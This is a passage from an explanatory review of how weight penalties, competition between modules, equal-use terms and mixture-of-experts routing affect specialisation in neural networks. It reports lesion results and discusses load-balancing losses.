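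Both studies measure which units are strongly connected, which is weak evidence about what those units do. Béna and Goodman found that a network can have a Q of 0.4 and almost no specialisation. The small networks also struggled to learn all their tasks, so the link between tasks and modularity appeared where performance was poor. Lesioning each cluster of units and testing all the tasks would show whether the clusters correspond to tasks.

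How a network grows can have a similar effect to its size. Wu and Gu trained 84-unit networks that started with no recurrent connections and gained ten every 500 training batches until they had 800, about 11 per cent of the possible number. These networks became more modular than ones that had 800 connections from the start, whichever rule Wu and Gu used to place the connections. Since the final number was the same, the difference must have come from having few connections early in training or from the order in which they were added.

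These findings seem to conflict with those of Csordás and colleagues, whose networks reused weights for new tasks when a layer ran out of capacity, but the two kinds of shortage differ. Tasks have to separate when each module is too small for two tasks but there are enough modules for all of them, whereas some tasks have to overlap when the whole network is too small. A cluster in one of Wu and Gu's smallest networks may therefore serve several related tasks, which would fit their suggestion that modular structure helps a small network reuse its circuits.

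A penalty on weights does not necessarily favour clusters, because it ignores where units are. *Growing Brains* (2023) gave each unit a position and penalised longer connections more heavily. In recurrent networks trained on tasks with shared components, units with similar functions ended up close together and connected to one another. The networks also balanced accuracy and sparsity better than networks trained with an ordinary L1 penalty or no penalty.

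### One active module at a time

Other designs limit how many modules can respond to an input instead of penalizing weights. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divide a 512-unit layer of an image classifier into four modules. For each image, the module with the highest total activity stays on and the other three are turned off. Within that layer, only the active module learns from the classification error.

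This limit alone could leave one module handling every picture, because a module that responds slightly more strongly receives more pictures, learns more from them and then responds more strongly still. The researchers therefore added two terms to the loss, neither of which uses the class labels. One favours having a single module respond clearly more strongly than the others to each picture, and the other favours equal use of the modules over a batch.

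Accuracy on 100 classes of photographs was 57.8 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for an ordinary network. Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialisation by the mutual information between a picture's class and its most active module, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1.39 if four equally used modules each have their own classes. The mutual information rose from 0.036 in the ordinary network to 0.649. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance.

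The ordinary network's score is a poor baseline because its four "modules" are arbitrary blocks of units in a fully connected layer. Even if it had groups of units dedicated to dogs or vehicles, the units in each group would have no reason to fall into the same block. The lesion results are a more useful comparison. The researchers assigned each class to the module that responded to it most often, silenced each module in turn, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy were lost.

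| Network and layer | Loss on the module's own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competitive, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, silencing a module damaged its own classes more than the others, but this gap barely changed when mutual information increased 18-fold. The ratio of the losses did rise, though, from about 1.5 to 2. In the third layer, the competitive modules were clearly more specialised by both the gap and the ratio. Some gap is expected in any network, because silencing a block that responds strongly to a class tends to damage that class most.

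Restricting the first fully connected layer to one active module lowered accuracy from 58.8 to 57.2 per cent in a single run, but the same restriction in the second or third layer did not lower it. As in the arithmetic networks, the early layer seems to hold features that many tasks need.

### Three pressures that often come together

A penalty on weights, a limit on active modules and a rule that equalises how much each module is used can all make a network look more specialised, but they favour different solutions.

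| Pressure | What it favours | What it doesn't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Price on weights | Fewer connections, and with L1 less mixing within units | Whether tasks separate, since tasks that need the same feature are cheaper together |
| Limit on active modules | Concentration of each *input* in a few modules | Which inputs share a module, since one could handle them all |
| Equal use | Inputs spread over every module | Whether the division follows the tasks |

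The experiments on arithmetic isolate the first pressure fairly well, because they compare otherwise similar networks with and without it. Rossigneux and Haroun's main network combines the other two pressures, but one of their controls removes the limit and keeps both extra terms in the loss, so every module stayed active during training. Which module was most active still came to depend on the class. However, accuracy fell when the researchers allowed only one module to respond, because the modules had learned to rely on one another. The extra terms were therefore enough to make the modules respond to different classes, but making each module sufficient by itself also required the limit.

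No control experiment removed only the equal-use term or only the term that favours a clear winner, so their separate effects are unknown. Requiring equal use can also force a task to be split among modules. If four modules must each handle a quarter of the inputs and one task accounts for half of them, at least two modules must work on that task. If the task accounts for 60 per cent, it needs two whole modules and part of a third, so some module must serve more than one task. With four modules, each can specialise in a single task only if every task's share of the inputs is a multiple of a quarter.

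### Experts in language models

Mixture-of-experts language models apply the last two pressures on a large scale. In some or all of their layers, they replace one large block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router, usually a single weight matrix, gives every expert a score. With top-k routing, only the k highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer sums their outputs, weighted by score. A model can then have many more weights without using many more for each token.

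The value of k limits how far the work on a token can be concentrated in one expert. With k = 1, one expert does all of the expert layer's work on a token, while with k = 2, two experts normally share it. But a task involves many tokens, and the router selects experts separately for each token in each layer. A task can therefore use every expert in a model even if each token uses only one per layer.

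Routers can collapse onto a few favourites for the same reason as competing modules, so developers usually add a load-balancing term. A common version for N experts with k = 1 is proportional to

N (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N),

where f is the fraction of tokens sent to an expert and P is the average probability the router gives it. When all the experts share the tokens equally, this equals 1. If the router sends everything to one expert with certainty, it equals N.

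Whether this term permits dedicated experts depends on which tokens it averages over. Suppose the router is confident and splits task A's tokens evenly between experts 1 and 2, and task B's evenly between experts 3 and 4. If half the tokens in a batch come from each task, every expert receives a quarter of them and the term is at its minimum of 1. If the batch contains only task A, the term is 2, and gradient descent will push task A's tokens towards experts 3 and 4 (original calculation). Averaging over large, mixed batches therefore allows more specialisation than balancing each document separately.

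Rossigneux and Haroun included a small image model with a learned top-1 router and standard load balancing. With four modules, it was about as accurate as their own method, and the mutual information between module and class was 0.50. With 16 modules, the mutual information rose to 0.90, but accuracy fell to 51.0 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for their method. The mutual information rose mostly because there were more modules to choose from. As a share of the maximum possible, it fell from 36 to 33 per cent, so splitting the layer into more modules did not make them more specialized by class.
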